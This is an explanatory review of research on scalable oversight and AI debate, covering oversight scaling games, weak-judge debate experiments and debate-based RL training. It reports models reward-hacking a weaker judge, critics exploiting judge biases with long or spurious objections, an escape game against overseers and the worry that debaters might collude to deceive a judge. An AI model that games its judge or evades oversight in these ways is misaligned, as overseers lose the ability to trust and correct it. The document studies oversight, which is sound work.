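Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in general ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from getting past it. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. When two models' ratings differ by 400 points, people should prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11.

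| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. The chain fails if any check fails, so it is worthwhile only if a smaller gap in strength between the two models makes each check much less likely to fail.

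Debate scores much higher, but the games have different rules and different odds of winning by guessing. The debate game follows the 2024 design of Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge chooses between two answers. If the judge also chooses between two answers here, guessing would win half the time, and 51.7% is barely better than that.

In debate, the trends as models become more capable are more encouraging. On TruthfulQA, a question set meant to test truthfulness, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful against the judge. Engels and colleagues found similar trends on two of three other question sets. In the code game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, though mainly because stronger attackers wrote more working backdoors, not because they hid them better. The debate results also depend on the debaters really opposing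 each other, and advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### A critic who is better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. No article was hidden from the judge. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

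An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. On the logic problems that Opus 4.6 attempted, a judge that called every solution right would have been 61% accurate but scored only 0.38.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
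|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
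| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate over consultancy, with gains of 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in plain accuracy. But in mathematics, consultancy made all three judges perform worse than they did with the solution alone. The gpt-oss pairing's apparent gain there disappears when debate is compared with giving the judge only the solution.

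The researchers concluded from the code and logic results that debate helps under two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the correct code verdicts they reviewed, the gpt-oss judge verified the solution 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one, having started to summarise the critic instead. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the analysis had five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two.

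Even the successful judges may have checked less than they seemed to. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Harder questions probably explain some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that judges were mostly accepting the critic's answer without checking it. Copying a better critic would also make a judge more accurate, as long as the critic is honest.

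These critics could agree with the proposer, so they had no particular reason to be dishonest. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the setup was a grader with extra steps, not an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to test versions in which debaters are trained to win.

### Training debaters to win

Training models to debate could make them more informative or just better at fooling the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama3-8B, on debates against itself about stories the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on human verdicts from earlier debates. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but did not improve when consultants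 were trained to persuade it.

The researchers also compared ways of presenting the arguments, averaging over models at different stages of training:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants with opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

AI judges were nine points more accurate with a debate than with one consultant, and seven of those points came without either side answering the other. They judged single-round debates, which left no room for rebuttals, just as accurately as longer ones. Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues either. For AI judges, then, the benefit came mostly from hearing both sides, or from hearing one good critic. The theorems about debate, by contrast, depend on each reply narrowing the dispute.

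By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start, while consultants quoted fewer and repeated themselves more.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each solution was right. This creates a risk of reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of solving the problems. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver did not win.

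| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The two-point gain is less certain than the paper's 99.9% probability implies, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

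The more important difference appeared after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak. A developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training, so a method is much safer to use if accuracy doesn't fall with further training.

Incentives also overrode instructions. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to solve the problems instead. A critic told to confirm correct solutions often did so at first but rarely by the end, because it earned nothing for agreeing.

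### When the critic exploits the judge

Adding an opponent introduces a second player that can learn to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote increasingly long comments and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The results for longer speeches in the detective debates hint that people may share this weakness.

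Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems under a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose in both experiments, but the results differ on whether the judge stays reliable. In the Wells experiment, the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems and judge the solutions, which left it little to learn.

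Kenton and colleagues also tried a version without a critic, in which the solver wrote its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. They suspect the format interfered with the model's mathematics. Small steps did not protect the judge against a solver trained to score well with it, at least without a critic to point out the weak step.

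Rebuttals did help in one case, when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge stayed more reliable with a critic than without one, and was more reliable still if the solver could reply to the critic. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference.

It's less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions without a critic made them more persuasive and less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, but selecting better critiques brought no measurable further gain. But Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better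 than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 problems and chose among a few dozen samples, while a long training run gives the solver many more chances to get around a fixed critic.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded critics according to the answer key. The critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but they got better at convincing the judge only slowly. A human judge could be easier or harder to convince. The judge and solver were similar models, and a person overseeing a far more capable system might fail in quite different ways. But Kenton and colleagues note that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, and the experiment tests that use fairly directly.

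### Would a jury help?

A debater trained against one judge can learn that judge's mistakes. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. For a jury to help in this way, its members must make different mistakes.

AI models often make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) had five small models judge whether answers were correct, and compared all ten possible three-model juries. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Picking models whose mistakes don't overlap might work better, but a developer would have to know in advance which questions each model gets wrong.

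A jury may still be more useful during training than these figures suggest, because its main purpose there is to catch tactics that work on only one judge. Arnesen and colleagues showed their models' arguments to a second judge, GPT-4o, that had not been used in training. The consultants' success with one judge was only loosely correlated with their success with the other (0.51), so a second judge would have exposed some of what they had learned. The correlation for debaters was 0.98, which is desirable if they had learned to argue well, but any tricks they had learned would probably have fooled both judges.

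### An attempt to train a branching debate

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained AI models on an actual argument tree, using prover-estimator debate. One model played the prover (Alice's role in the theory) and another played the estimator (Bob's role). The claims were about long stories, and a stronger model judged the last claim in each debate.

Neither player learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's reward was mostly at or below zero, and its behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate, one subclaim didn't represent the claim above it, and the next was barely related to either. The estimator gave nearly every subclaim a probability close to 50%, although it could read the story.

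Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale, because incentives that favour honesty in theory may not produce it through ordinary training. Their evidence can't separate the two explanations, since most of the work used a model with one billion parameters and even the largest model had only eight billion. The larger model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training and also failed to learn. The trees were also too shallow to test how well the protocol handles obfuscated arguments. The experiments do show that a model must be able to split a claim sensibly before it can be rewarded for doing so honestly.
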